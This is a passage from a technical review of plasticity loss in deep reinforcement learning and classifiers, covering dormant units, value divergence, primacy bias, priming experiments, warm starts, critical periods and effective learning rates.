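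The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The offline test shows that dormancy can develop without changing inputs, but changing inputs might still add to it when an agent collects its own data. Neither experiment tested this by changing the inputs while keeping the target for each input fixed. Fixed random targets also differ from bootstrapped ones in average size, which can itself affect plasticity. Units can also die without changing targets, since Gulcehre and colleagues found that high learning rates killed units in agents that only imitated recorded actions. Overly large update steps would explain both that result and the dormancy seen with changing targets.

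Elsayed and Mahmood take a different view of the role of targets. According to Klein and colleagues, the two argue that a network can in theory adapt to new labels by changing only its output layer, while new inputs may force it to relearn its features. They therefore associate changing targets with catastrophic forgetting and changing inputs with loss of plasticity.

The argument works if the change only renames the classes, because a network that can tell cats from dogs needs only to swap two sets of output weights when the labels swap. It fails when each image gets an arbitrary new label, because the features then have to change. The last hidden layer in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 128 units, and an output layer cannot in general fit 10,000 arbitrary labels using 128 fixed features. Value learning lies somewhere between these cases, since the old features may or may not be able to express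 the new value estimates.

A more general difficulty with Elsayed and Mahmood's argument is that it covers only what adaptation requires, whereas gradient descent updates every layer at once. Even when a new output layer would be enough, the error from the changed targets passes back into the hidden layers, where it can kill units that did not need to change.

### The unlearning phase

Another experiment in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* examined what happens to the hidden layers just after the targets change. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network on random labels for handwritten digits until it had memorised them, then shuffled the labels and continued training with the same weights and optimiser state. In the first phase after the shuffle, which they call erasing, the network lost confidence in its old answers and the number of dead units rose sharply. In the second,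 it learned the new labels and some of the dead units recovered.

The erasing phase is dangerous because the examples push a unit in the same direction. Ordinarily some examples push a unit's output up and others push it down, so their gradients partly cancel. When a network is confidently wrong about nearly everything, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower all the confident predictions together. Lyle and colleagues found that the early updates tended to raise or lower a unit's z on every training input at once, and that the gradients were largest during this period. In the numerical example above, both errors were likewise positive and large.

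If z becomes negative on all the data, the unit dies. If z becomes positive on all the data, the unit is linearised but still learns, because the factor 1[z > 0] is always 1. If every unit in a layer is linearised, the layer computes a linear function that the next layer's weights could absorb, so the network effectively has one fewer layer. Lyle and colleagues also saw linearised units increase suddenly after task changes in convolutional networks with other activation functions, so using an activation function without a zero region does not remove the problem.

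The same thing could happen in value learning whenever the targets for most states rise together, as they do when an agent starts finding more reward. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is multiplied by its outgoing weight, so raising every prediction tends to push units with positive outgoing weights up, towards linearisation, and units with negative outgoing weights down, towards death. The linearised units can recover once the errors begin to differ in sign, but most of the dead ones cannot. Each change in the targets would therefore leave more dead units, which fits the jumps that Sokar and colleagues saw at each shuffle.

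Applying that account to reinforcement learning is an extrapolation, because Lyle and colleagues observed the two phases in classifiers whose labels all changed at once. They also conclude that dead or linearised units don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because several independent mechanisms can each reduce it, and preventing one may not stop the others.

### Loss of rank and shrinking gradients

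In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to derive loss of plasticity from the way a replay-based agent trains. They treat training as a series of rounds. In each round, the agent adds one episode to its replay buffer and fits its value function to the whole buffer, starting from the weights it reached in the previous round. They argue that these starting weights lack two advantages of random weights.

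The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights, evaluated at the two inputs. This product indicates how much a small training step on one input changes the prediction on the other. If the NTK has full rank, small steps can change the predictions in any combination, but if its rank is low, they cannot produce some combinations. A unit that is dead on all the inputs contributes nothing to any entry.

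A sufficiently large network with random weights has a full-rank NTK with probability 1. Wu and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer applies after training, but they do not prove that the rank must fall. The evidence that it does is empirical. Lyle and colleagues computed the NTK on batches of 64 inputs for networks that had lost plasticity in different ways, and found that all of these NTKs were closer to low rank than a fresh network's. One of the networks had many dead units, while another had only been trained on targets with a large mean.

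The second advantage is a gradient of reasonable size. If the previous round ended at a minimum, the older data produce no gradient until their targets change. Wu and colleagues show that the gradient at the start of round k is therefore

(1/k) · (gradient from the newest episode) + (effect of changed targets)

After 1,000 episodes, the newest episode has a weight of only 1/1,000. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so training may stall at saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but not at a minimum.

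To reach this conclusion they have to drop the second term. They can do so for the last step of an episode, where nothing remains to be estimated and the target is just the reward. At every earlier step the target includes an estimate that changes between rounds, and Sokar and colleagues hold this change responsible for dormancy. Its effect may also shrink as the estimates settle, but the theorem does not show how fast.

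Real agents also violate the other assumptions. They take a few gradient steps at a time without reaching a minimum in each round, and they eventually overwrite old data. In Wu and colleagues' Atari runs, the buffer held 1 million transitions and training lasted 10 million steps, so for most of that time the share of new data was no longer shrinking. A small gradient also doesn't necessarily indicate lost plasticity, because the network may already fit most of the buffer well.

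Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, changes which transitions the agent trains on and leaves the network alone. Each transition gets a weight

weight = max(w_min, 1 − age / T)

and the agent draws transitions with probability proportional to their weights. In the SAC experiments, T was 80,000 steps and w_min was 0.1. A new transition has a weight of 1, one that is 40,000 steps old has a weight of 0.5, and anything older than 72,000 steps has a weight of 0.1. With 1 million transitions in the buffer, the newest 7 per cent would make up about 30 per cent of the training data.

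On Humanoid Run, SAC's average return rose from 190 with uniform sampling to 229, though the standard deviation also rose, from 8 to 37. The method also helped at replay ratios of 1, 2 and 5, most of all at 5. When Wu and colleagues reversed the weights to favour old transitions, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling and its gradients were smaller.

These results fit the primacy bias at least as well as they fit a theory of shrinking gradients. Giving less weight to old data improved learning and giving it more made learning worse, as one would expect if agents train too much on their early experience. The theory also does not easily explain one of the comparisons. When the term 1 − age/T was squared, recent data still got more weight than old data, but the average return fell to 133, well below the return with uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues attribute this to giving old samples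 too little weight, an effect their theorem does not predict.

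## Experiments that overtrain an agent on its first data

An agent that samples its replay buffer uniformly is equally likely to pick any stored transition at a given moment, but over a whole run it trains far more on early experience than on later experience. Priming experiments exaggerate this imbalance by overtraining the agent on its first data, to test whether the imbalance does lasting harm. Priming does harm agents, but one group that examined the networks found value divergence. The better evidence for overfitting in the ordinary sense comes from other experiments.

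### How often an agent replays its early data

When the buffer holds s transitions, each draw has a 1/s chance of picking any particular one. An agent that makes k updates per step, with B transitions in each batch, therefore draws that transition kB/s times per step on average. Summing from the step t at which it entered the buffer to the end of training at step T gives

expected draws ≈ kB · ln(T/t)

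With one update per step, a batch of 256 and a run of 1 million steps, the agent draws a transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times and one from step 500,000 about 177 times. A third of all draws come from the first tenth of its experience, and 15 per cent come from the last half. Raising the number of updates per step to nine multiplies every count by nine but leaves the proportions unchanged.

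In *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove bounds that grow with the same logarithm. They conclude that resets don't remove the imbalance, because older transitions are still drawn more times however often the agent resets. That is true of the run as a whole, but draws made before a reset don't affect the new weights. If the agent resets its whole network at step 200,000, then by step 400,000 the new network has trained 177 times on every transition from before the reset and 74 times on one from step 300,000. Some imbalance remains, but it is far smaller than before.

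The formula also assumes that the buffer never fills. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual buffer as holding a fixed number of transitions, often 1 million, and discarding the oldest when full. From then on, each new transition gets kB draws before it is discarded, regardless of when it arrived. Nikishin and colleagues kept every transition in their SAC experiments but only the latest 100,000 in their DrQ experiments. Resets improved both agents, so the problem they fix does not depend on an agent replaying its first transitions until the end of training.

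### Heavy priming and the failing agent's buffer

To test whether sampling the same transitions many times can harm an agent, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on quadruped-run. They let the agent collect 100 transitions, updated it 100,000 times on only those, and then resumed normal training. With the usual batch size of 256, each transition was sampled about 256,000 times, roughly a hundred times more than in an ordinary run of 1 million steps. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

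Overtraining an agent on its first data is called heavy priming. Repeating the experiment with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not help the agent recover at any of the eleven strengths tested, from 0.00001 to 1.

The primed and unprimed agents had the same network, settings and task, so the extra updates must have caused the failure, rather than a task that was too hard or a network that was too small. But the experiment doesn't show how the updates caused it. A primed agent with a bad policy collects bad data, so it might have failed only because it never saw anything worth learning from.

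Nikishin and colleagues tested that possibility in a second experiment. They trained SAC on the same task at 9 updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then restarted the agent with new weights and gave it the failing agent's replay buffer. Over ten runs, its returns rose quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected useful data that it could not learn from.

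The result also shows that 9 updates per step are not harmful in themselves, since the new agent coped with them when it started with a large and varied buffer. It doesn't prove that the old buffer alone was sufficient, because the new agent also collected its own data. It also doesn't show that the failing agent had overfitted, because any lasting damage to the weights would have produced the same result.

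Nobody would prime a working agent this heavily, but a high replay ratio has a milder version of the same effect. Without resets, SAC's interquartile mean score over ten DeepMind Control tasks was 500 with 1 update per step, 459 with 9, 301 with 32, 149 with 128 and 39 with 256. The first two scores are within each other's margin of error, but the decline after that is clear.

Nikishin and colleagues had also seen a critic diverge. In a run of DrQ on walker-stand, a task where a body has to stand up, the predicted values became far too large. They found that in such cases the values had still not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. They treated divergence as a further problem that resets happen to solve, but two years later Hussing and colleagues argued that it was the main problem.

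### The priming experiment repeated

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on finger-spin, a simple task in which a finger has to keep a hinged body turning, and recorded what happened inside the critic. They collected 1,000 transitions with random actions, then primed SAC for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, with five runs for each. Agents primed with more updates took longer to start learning, but many eventually learned.

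| | Nikishin and colleagues | Hussing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | quadruped-run | finger-spin |
| Transitions before priming | 100 | 1,000 |
| Priming updates | 100,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 |
| Draws per transition, at a batch of 256 | 256,000 | 6,400 to 25,600 |
| Afterwards | No recovery in almost 1 million new transitions | Slow recovery in many runs, while some got stuck |

The two results are compatible because Hussing and colleagues used an easier task, ten times as much data and at most a tenth as many draws per transition. Their experiment shows that an agent can recover from priming, but not that the agent on quadruped-run would have recovered with more time.

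The critic's estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously during priming, even for the states and actions in the buffer that the critic was training on. The larger the estimates became, the lower the agent's eventual returns.

After priming, some agents had to unlearn the inflated values before they could improve. In the others, the values crashed from very high to very low as the effective rank of the critic's features fell. New data sometimes restored the rank, but some agents stayed stuck. Hussing and colleagues suspect that a stuck agent's policy has collapsed, so it keeps repeating the same behaviour and rarely encounters anything new. They suggest this may be why the agent in the original experiment never recovered.

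### How unseen actions inflate the values of seen ones

When SAC computes a target, it takes the next action from the current policy. The agent may never have tried that action in that state, so there may be no recorded reward to correct the critic's estimate. The actor worsens this problem because it learns to choose the actions the critic rates most highly, and so tends to pick ones the critic overestimates. In normal training, the agent soon tries these actions and gets less reward than the critic predicted, which corrects the critic. During priming, the agent collects no new data, so these overestimates remain uncorrected.

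A small example shows how the error reaches actions that are in the data. Suppose the critic values a recorded action at w and, through generalisation, always values the policy's untried next action at 1.2w. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 1.188w, which is always higher than w, so each update raises both w and the target. If w starts at 10 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target, it reaches 93 after 100 updates and 630 after 200, although no return can exceed 100. If the critic instead valued the untried action at 0.9w, the estimate would settle at about 9.

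*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) calls this feedback self-excitation and identifies it as the trigger for divergence in agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of data. Its analysis does not extend to agents that keep collecting new data, but an agent is in effect learning offline during priming.

Hussing and colleagues tested two steps in this causal explanation. To test the role of untried actions, they added a term to the actor's loss that kept its choices close to the actions in the buffer. The values then diverged much less, though still somewhat, so untried actions are an important part of the cause. This term would be a poor remedy in normal training because it also stops the agent from exploring.

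Hussing and colleagues also varied the optimiser. The divergence almost disappeared with gradient descent plus momentum, which has an average like Adam's m but no v. It was even larger than with Adam when they used RMSProp, which has v but no m. This comparison suggests that the division by √v is responsible, although Hussing and colleagues often blame "momentum" in general. One likely reason is that the division keeps steps at roughly full size even when gradients are small, so a slight but persistent upward error can move the weights a long way. The slow adaptation of v would add to this once the gradients start to grow.

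The optimiser test used ELU, a smoother activation function than ReLU, because plain gradient descent made the actor diverge with ReLU units. Hussing and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation, but both critics diverged. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, each reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. With ReLU units, dropout recovered a good part of the lost return.

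### Keeping the critic's features at unit length

The remedy that Hussing and colleagues propose is a one-line change to the critic. Before the last layer, they divide the vector of features φ by its length:

Q(s,a) = w · φ(s,a) / ‖φ(s,a)‖

Dividing the features (3, 4) by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and dividing (300, 400) by its length gives the same result. The earlier layers can now change only the direction of the features. If the values need to be larger, the last layer's weights w have to grow.

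This also breaks the loop in the example above. The untried action could be worth 1.2 times as much there because its features could be 1.2 times as long, which is now impossible. If only the last layer learns, an update that raises the recorded action's value by 1 can raise its target by at most 0.99, so the error shrinks. In a real network, the earlier layers also learn and the data contain many transitions, so this argument explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

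With unit-length features, the critic's values had not diverged after 100,000 priming updates on finger-spin, and the agent began learning at once. Hussing and colleagues also ran normal training on 15 DeepMind Control tasks for 500,000 steps, with ten runs per task. At both 8 and 32 updates per step, SAC with unit-length features scored far better than plain SAC. With 8 updates per step, it matched the mean and interquartile mean scores of an agent that used periodic resets and 32 updates per step.

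The agent with unit-length features still did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting its actor recovered much of the difference. Resetting both the actor and the critic helped a little more and gave it the highest mean and interquartile mean of all the agents at 32 updates per step. Resets must therefore fix something besides value divergence in the critic.

On one task, hopper-hop, plain SAC with resets did better than SAC with unit-length features. Hussing and colleagues thought that using the lower of the two critics' estimates might make the agent too pessimistic to explore. When they removed the second critic, the agent with unit-length features overtook the one with resets, but using a single critic made learning unstable in some other environments.

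The result was the opposite on the dog tasks, where SAC with resets never did better than a random policy but SAC with unit-length features learned well with a single update per step. Resets help only if the agent finds some reward before each reset, and on these tasks its value estimates diverged before it could.

### What remains of the primacy bias

An overfitted critic should predict well on the data it has seen and badly elsewhere. But the diverged critics predicted absurd values even for the transitions they were training on, and their training losses became very large. Hussing and colleagues conclude that these critics had failed to fit their early data.

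Because values also diverge late in normal training, they think divergence depends on how well the buffer covers the possible states and actions, and only indirectly on the agent's age. On this view, early data are dangerous because there are so few of them.

Much of the original argument still holds. Too many updates on too little data can cause lasting damage, and a fresh network can learn from data that the damaged one cannot use. Nikishin and colleagues had defined the primacy bias broadly and acknowledged that it could have several causes. But Hussing and colleagues dispute that the agent overfits. According to Klein and colleagues, researchers have since moved from early overfitting as an explanation to causes they can measure directly, such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank.

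### Evidence for overfitting without divergence

Overfitting may still contribute when value estimates do not diverge. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023), Li, Kumar and colleagues normalised the critic's last-layer features from the start, much as Hussing and colleagues would later recommend. They recorded all the data from one successful SAC agent and fed them gradually to new agents, which trained at 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step. On fish-swim, over eight runs, returns still fell as the number of updates per step rose.

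All the new agents received the same good data, so poor exploration can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues then shuffled the recording so that the first transitions no longer came from a beginner's policy. Returns fell in the same way, so the damage doesn't require bad early behaviour. This fits the view that the damage comes from having little data.

They measured the TD error on the training data and on held-out transitions. At higher replay ratios, the training error was lower (except at a ratio of 20) and the held-out error was higher, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Overestimating the value of untried actions did not seem to explain it, because on this task the gap between the values of the policy's actions and those of the recorded actions hardly changed with the replay ratio.

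The evidence is weaker on tasks other than fish-swim. Li and colleagues used several measures to pick the best of the four replay ratios and ranked each choice from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). On fish-swim, picking the ratio with the lowest held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, while the other measures gave 2.2 to 2.4. Over seven tasks, its advantage was small, at 1.61 against 1.70 for the next best measure. They caution that overfitting is hard to quantify when the targets keep moving, and that untried actions may be partly responsible for the overfitting.

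Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that larger critics had lower errors on both the training data and the held-out data. Ordinary overfitting would predict worse held-out performance from larger networks, because they can memorise more, so this result is a further reason for caution about that explanation. It was the small critics that got worse on held-out data when larger batches improved their fit to the training data.

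To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained an extra critic to predict the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, the extra critic had a high held-out error whatever its own size. They attribute the problem mainly to the poor targets that a small critic produces, and call it TD-overfitting to distinguish it from memorisation. A high held-out TD error can therefore mean that the critic is fitting bad targets too closely, even if it has memorised nothing.

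Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, separated the two problems by experiment. They trained TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC, on dog-walk with an architecture designed to prevent divergence, and kept 5 per cent of the transitions out of training. They also reset the simulator to the held-out states, let the current policy choose an action, and compared the critic's prediction with the outcome. The critic's error was lowest on the training data, higher on the held-out data and highest on the current policy's own actions. Overfitting explains the first increase. They call the second misgeneralisation, because the current policy chooses actions unlike those in the data.

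The overestimation grew as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and then to 16. The estimates never diverged completely, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade. An agent's first experience can therefore cause lasting errors even when its architecture prevents divergence.

To fix this, they trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and used it to simulate the results of the current policy's actions. Simulated transitions made up only 5 per cent of each batch, but the agent then trained stably at 8 updates per step without resets. This supports the idea that the critic had lacked data on the actions the current policy takes.

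### Priming without value estimates

Researchers can also look for overfitting in world models, where value divergence cannot occur because the models learn from recorded outcomes and have no bootstrapped targets. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied MBPO, which trains a SAC agent mostly on transitions simulated by a world model. On Hopper, a one-legged running task, they trained the world model five or ten times as often as usual, and the agent's returns fell significantly. Training the agent itself more often on the simulated data helped up to about 80 updates per step.

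Qiao and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with the failing agent's buffer. They saved the policy of an agent that had failed with an overtrained world model and used it, instead of random actions, to collect the first data for a new run with the same settings. Over five runs, the new agents learned faster, scored higher and had more accurate world models. But the new run did not inherit the failed agent's whole buffer, and even a failed policy probably reaches more useful states than random actions do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the first data matter than that the old world model had lost its ability to learn.

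*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the heavy priming experiment on a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The model was trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to prefer the better one. One copy trained normally on mathematical data, while the other first made 200 updates on a single small batch and then trained on the rest. The primed copy was still worse at mathematics when the data ran out. Direct preference optimisation doesn't use value estimates, so value divergence can't be the reason, and overfitting is a natural explanation. But the primed copy had only the remaining data in which to recover, so the damage may have been temporary, as it often was on finger-spin.

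Kang and colleagues looked for the primacy bias in a SAC agent with layer normalisation, trained at 10 updates per step. Every 100,000 steps, they measured the critic's loss on transitions of different ages. Even an agent that had been reset seven times developed a high loss on its newest transitions, which they interpret as a sign that it was still overfitting its early data. But the newest transitions have also been sampled the fewest times, so any network would probably fit them less well.

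Their remedy reduces a transition's chance of being in a batch by 0.01 per cent for every step of its age until, after about 23,000 steps, it is a tenth of a new transition's chance. Without this lower limit, old data nearly vanish from training and performance can suffer. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that methods with a similar preference for recent data can perform very differently, depending on how widely they spread their draws over the buffer. This might explain why the squared version of Sample Weight Decay did so badly.

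### Early damage in noisy environments

If an agent relies too heavily on its early data, noise should make the problem worse, because random errors in the observations average out over a long run only if the agent weights early and late samples similarly. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore expected methods for preserving plasticity to help more as noise increases. They tested this with SAC on humanoid-walk, quadruped-run and walker-run at 1, 4 and 8 updates per step, adding controlled amounts of noise to either the observations or the actions.

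With noisy observations, the advantage of periodic resets did grow as the noise increased. With noisy actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow. Bordne and Biedenkapp did not directly test whether early errors failed to average out, so the result is consistent with their reasoning but does not confirm it.

They also tracked the critic's plasticity under the strongest observation noise on the two harder tasks, at 4 updates per step. Most of the plasticity loss came very early in training, and noise made it worse. In agents with periodic resets, plasticity fell again after each reset, but by less each time. Each new network starts with a larger buffer than the one before, so this agrees with the experiment on the failing agent's buffer, where a fresh network trained safely at a high replay ratio once it had plenty of data.

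Value divergence was the more serious problem on quadruped-run. Under the strongest observation noise, plain SAC's predicted values grew enormously, and training never recovered. On humanoid-walk the values did not diverge, yet plain SAC scored about as badly as the agents with resets, layer normalisation or both. Something other than divergence must limit performance there, probably in part the noise itself, which hides the body's true position from any agent.

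Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy environments, stable value estimates matter more than avoiding overfitting to early samples. Layer normalisation mostly prevented divergence but still allowed some loss of plasticity, so the two problems can occur separately. With so few runs and tasks, the relative importance of each is uncertain.

### Telling early which runs will diverge

If divergence causes the worst failures, an agent's early value estimates should help to predict them. Bu, Peng and colleagues tested this on 612 runs of SAC and TD3 in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026). They used very wide critics, with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation, and stopped any run whose critic loss or predicted values exploded. At 4 updates per step, they stopped 31 of 64 SAC runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. The runs on each task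 differed only in their random seed.

Bu and colleagues measured how fast the predicted values grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000, then tested how well this growth separated the runs they later stopped for divergence from the rest. A score of 0.5 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Early growth scored 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant. The share of dormant units at step 15,000 scored only 0.38 and 0.37, so a high share was not a sign of coming divergence. At that step, the values in runs that later diverged were typically still less than a hundredth of the level at which the runs were stopped.

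Dormancy and divergence also did not occur together on HalfCheetah. At 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but its values stayed in the hundreds and the agent kept improving. The dormant units may still have hurt its performance, because Bu and colleagues found that agents with periodically reset critics finished ahead of those without resets in all six paired runs.

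These results come from networks chosen because they often diverge. With the standard width of 256 units and smaller batches, values on Walker2d stayed bounded over 40,000 steps even at 16 updates per step. Preventing divergence also did not always improve performance. On Walker2d at 4 updates per step, layer normalisation reduced exploding runs from 17 of 32 to none, but the median return was lower than without it.

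## Early training in classifiers and language models

An agent's early training affects both its network and the data it later collects, so researchers can't easily tell which of the two caused the harm. With image classifiers, researchers choose the data themselves. Their experiments, most of which predate the work on agents, show that early training can leave a network with lasting lower accuracy on images it has not seen, even when it still fits new training data almost perfectly. It is much less certain that pre-training harms language models in a similar way.

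### Warm-started classifiers

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained classifiers on a random half of their training images until they converged, then continued on all of them. This is a warm start. For comparison, they trained freshly initialised networks on all the images from the beginning. The warm-started networks fitted the training data just as well but were usually less accurate on held-out images. With Adam, the accuracies in per cent were:

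| Network | Images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (18 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet (18 layers) | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet (18 layers) | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three layers, tanh units | CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Three layers, tanh units | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The first half of the images came from the same source as the second, so it was a smaller but not misleading sample. Dead ReLU units can't explain the drop in performance in the tanh networks, although tanh units can saturate. A warm start made little difference to logistic regression, probably because it has no hidden layers and its loss function has no poor local minima.

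A few epochs (passes through the data) on half the images were enough to lower the final accuracy. When Ash and Adams added images 1,000 at a time and trained the network to convergence after each addition, the accuracy gap widened as training went on. An agent with a growing replay buffer trains under much the same conditions.

Ash and Adams tried to close the gap between warm-started and fresh networks by tuning, using every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both rounds of training. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had so little in common with their starting weights that they had in effect begun again. Penalties on large weights helped both kinds of network but left the gap in place. They finally closed it with shrink and perturb, which later researchers adopted for reinforcement learning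 agents.

Early training on other data can also help. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one set of images and then on only a few images from another, it often did better than a fresh network. Once they added enough of the new images, the fresh network frequently did better.

### Critical periods

An animal whose sight is obstructed early in life may never see normally, even after the obstruction is removed. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a convolutional network. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp images, and its error was up to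 three times as high.

They also blurred the images for 40 epochs and varied when the blurring began. The network was most sensitive around epoch 30, while it was still improving quickly, and blurring late in training had little or no effect.

The network recovered fully from an early period in which the images were upside down or the labels were consistently swapped. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images.

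In the main experiment the learning rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so a network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs began training on sharp ones at about a twentieth of the original rate. The lower rate could account for some of the damage, but not all of it, because Achille and colleagues found similar trends with a constant learning rate. Dead units don't seem to be necessary, since *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the effect in networks without ReLU units.

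### Old features that are nearly good enough

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) proposed an explanation that also fits these results. The researchers trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs, altering the training data less and less over the first 1,000 and using the full, correct dataset for the last 1,500. Test error was 14.8 per cent for a network trained on correct data throughout. It was 16.8 per cent when some of the early labels were random and changed every epoch, 19.2 per cent when the wrong labels stayed the same until corrected, and 23.4 per cent when the dataset started small and grew. Training error was between 0.17 and 0.20 per cent in all four cases.

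The growing dataset most resembles a replay buffer, and it did the most damage.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to keep features it has already learned if they are useful for the new data, even when better ones exist. They call these legacy features. If the old features are useless, the network has to learn new ones, and its final performance does not suffer. They tested this by training networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of correct examples, then for 800 epochs on the full dataset. After the first stage, they measured how useful the features were by retraining only the output layer on the full data. Networks whose features gave about 30 per cent accuracy recovered almost completely, while those whose features gave about 60 per cent finished clearly worse.

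The worst data did less harm than the moderately bad data, which is good evidence that dead units were not the main cause in these classifiers. If early training had harmed the classifiers by killing units, the worst data should have done at least as much harm.

Legacy features would also explain why blurring did more harm than noise. Features learned from blurred images still work reasonably well on sharp ones, so the network keeps them, whereas features learned from noise are of little use. Upside-down images and swapped labels need much the same features as the originals, so keeping them does no harm.

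Igl and colleagues also trained a fresh network on the labels that a damaged network gave to the training images. The fresh network was as accurate on test images as one trained on correct data throughout. The damaged networks labelled about 99.8 per cent of the training images correctly, which makes this result less surprising. But it resembles the experiment in which a new SAC agent succeeded with a failing agent's replay buffer. In both cases the data contained the information needed to perform well, and the old network's weights kept it from using that information.

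### The lazy regime and feature learning

A network that keeps its old features and merely recombines them is close to what theorists call the lazy regime. Its weights move so little that a first-order approximation describes its output:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the weights at the start of the current stage of training, θ for the current weights, and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output can still depend on the input x in a complicated way, but the gradients at θ₀ act as fixed features, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. The neural tangent kernel, which consists of products of these gradients, also stays fixed.

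A simple example is a network that computes a·b·x, where the weights a and b both start at 2. For x = 1, the output is 4 and the gradient with respect to each weight is 2. If both weights rise by 0.01, the linear approximation gives 4.04 and the true output is 4.0401. If both rise by 1, the approximation gives 8 but the true output is 9. The network has then left the lazy regime, because changing one weight has altered the effect of changing the other.

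The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the hidden layers change how they represent the inputs. All real networks change their features somewhat, so the distinction is one of degree. Lazy training can fit a training set perfectly, but it generalises well only when the old features suit the new task.

### Raising the effective learning rate

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then generalises almost perfectly. Several theories describe this as a change from lazy training to feature learning. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, conjecture that overwriting features learned from earlier data requires the same training dynamics as replacing random initial features during grokking. If so, a method that speeds up grokking should also reduce the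 primacy bias, a term they use broadly for any case in which early data make a network generalise worse later.

Their method raises the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights it changes. In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. A step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. For a learning rate η and weights of length ‖θ‖, the effective rate is

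η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent

η / ‖θ‖ for Adam

If the weights double in length, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter with gradient descent and to half with Adam, even if η stays the same. Growing weights are therefore a rival explanation for lost plasticity in agents. Lyle and colleagues rescale each layer's weights to their original length during training, so that η alone sets the effective rate. They then raise η from time to time, either on a fixed schedule or when a change in the loss suggests that the data have changed.

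Lyle and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had to learn addition modulo 117 from a fifth of the possible sums. Such networks usually fitted their training sums within about 1,000 steps. The researchers then kept the learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, before raising it. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led the network to generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

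Changing a network's features was not always enough to make it generalise. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, networks with rescaled weights failed to generalise at all until the team also shrank the inputs to the attention layer. A network can evidently move from one poor set of features to another.

In the warm-start experiment, networks trained on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on the full dataset for another 70, with five runs each. When the weights were rescaled and the learning rate was raised a second time, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever share of the data they had started with. Networks whose weights could grow received updates of similar size, but their features changed less in the second stage, and their final accuracy still depended on the starting share. These results fit the conjecture well, but a high effective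 learning rate has other effects, such as moving the weights out of narrow minima, and the experiment doesn't separate these from feature learning.

Lyle and colleagues also counted dead units in networks whose layers had different learning rates. Settings with more dead units overall had larger warm-start gaps. But within a setting, networks that started with less data could have more dead units than the others without generalising much worse.

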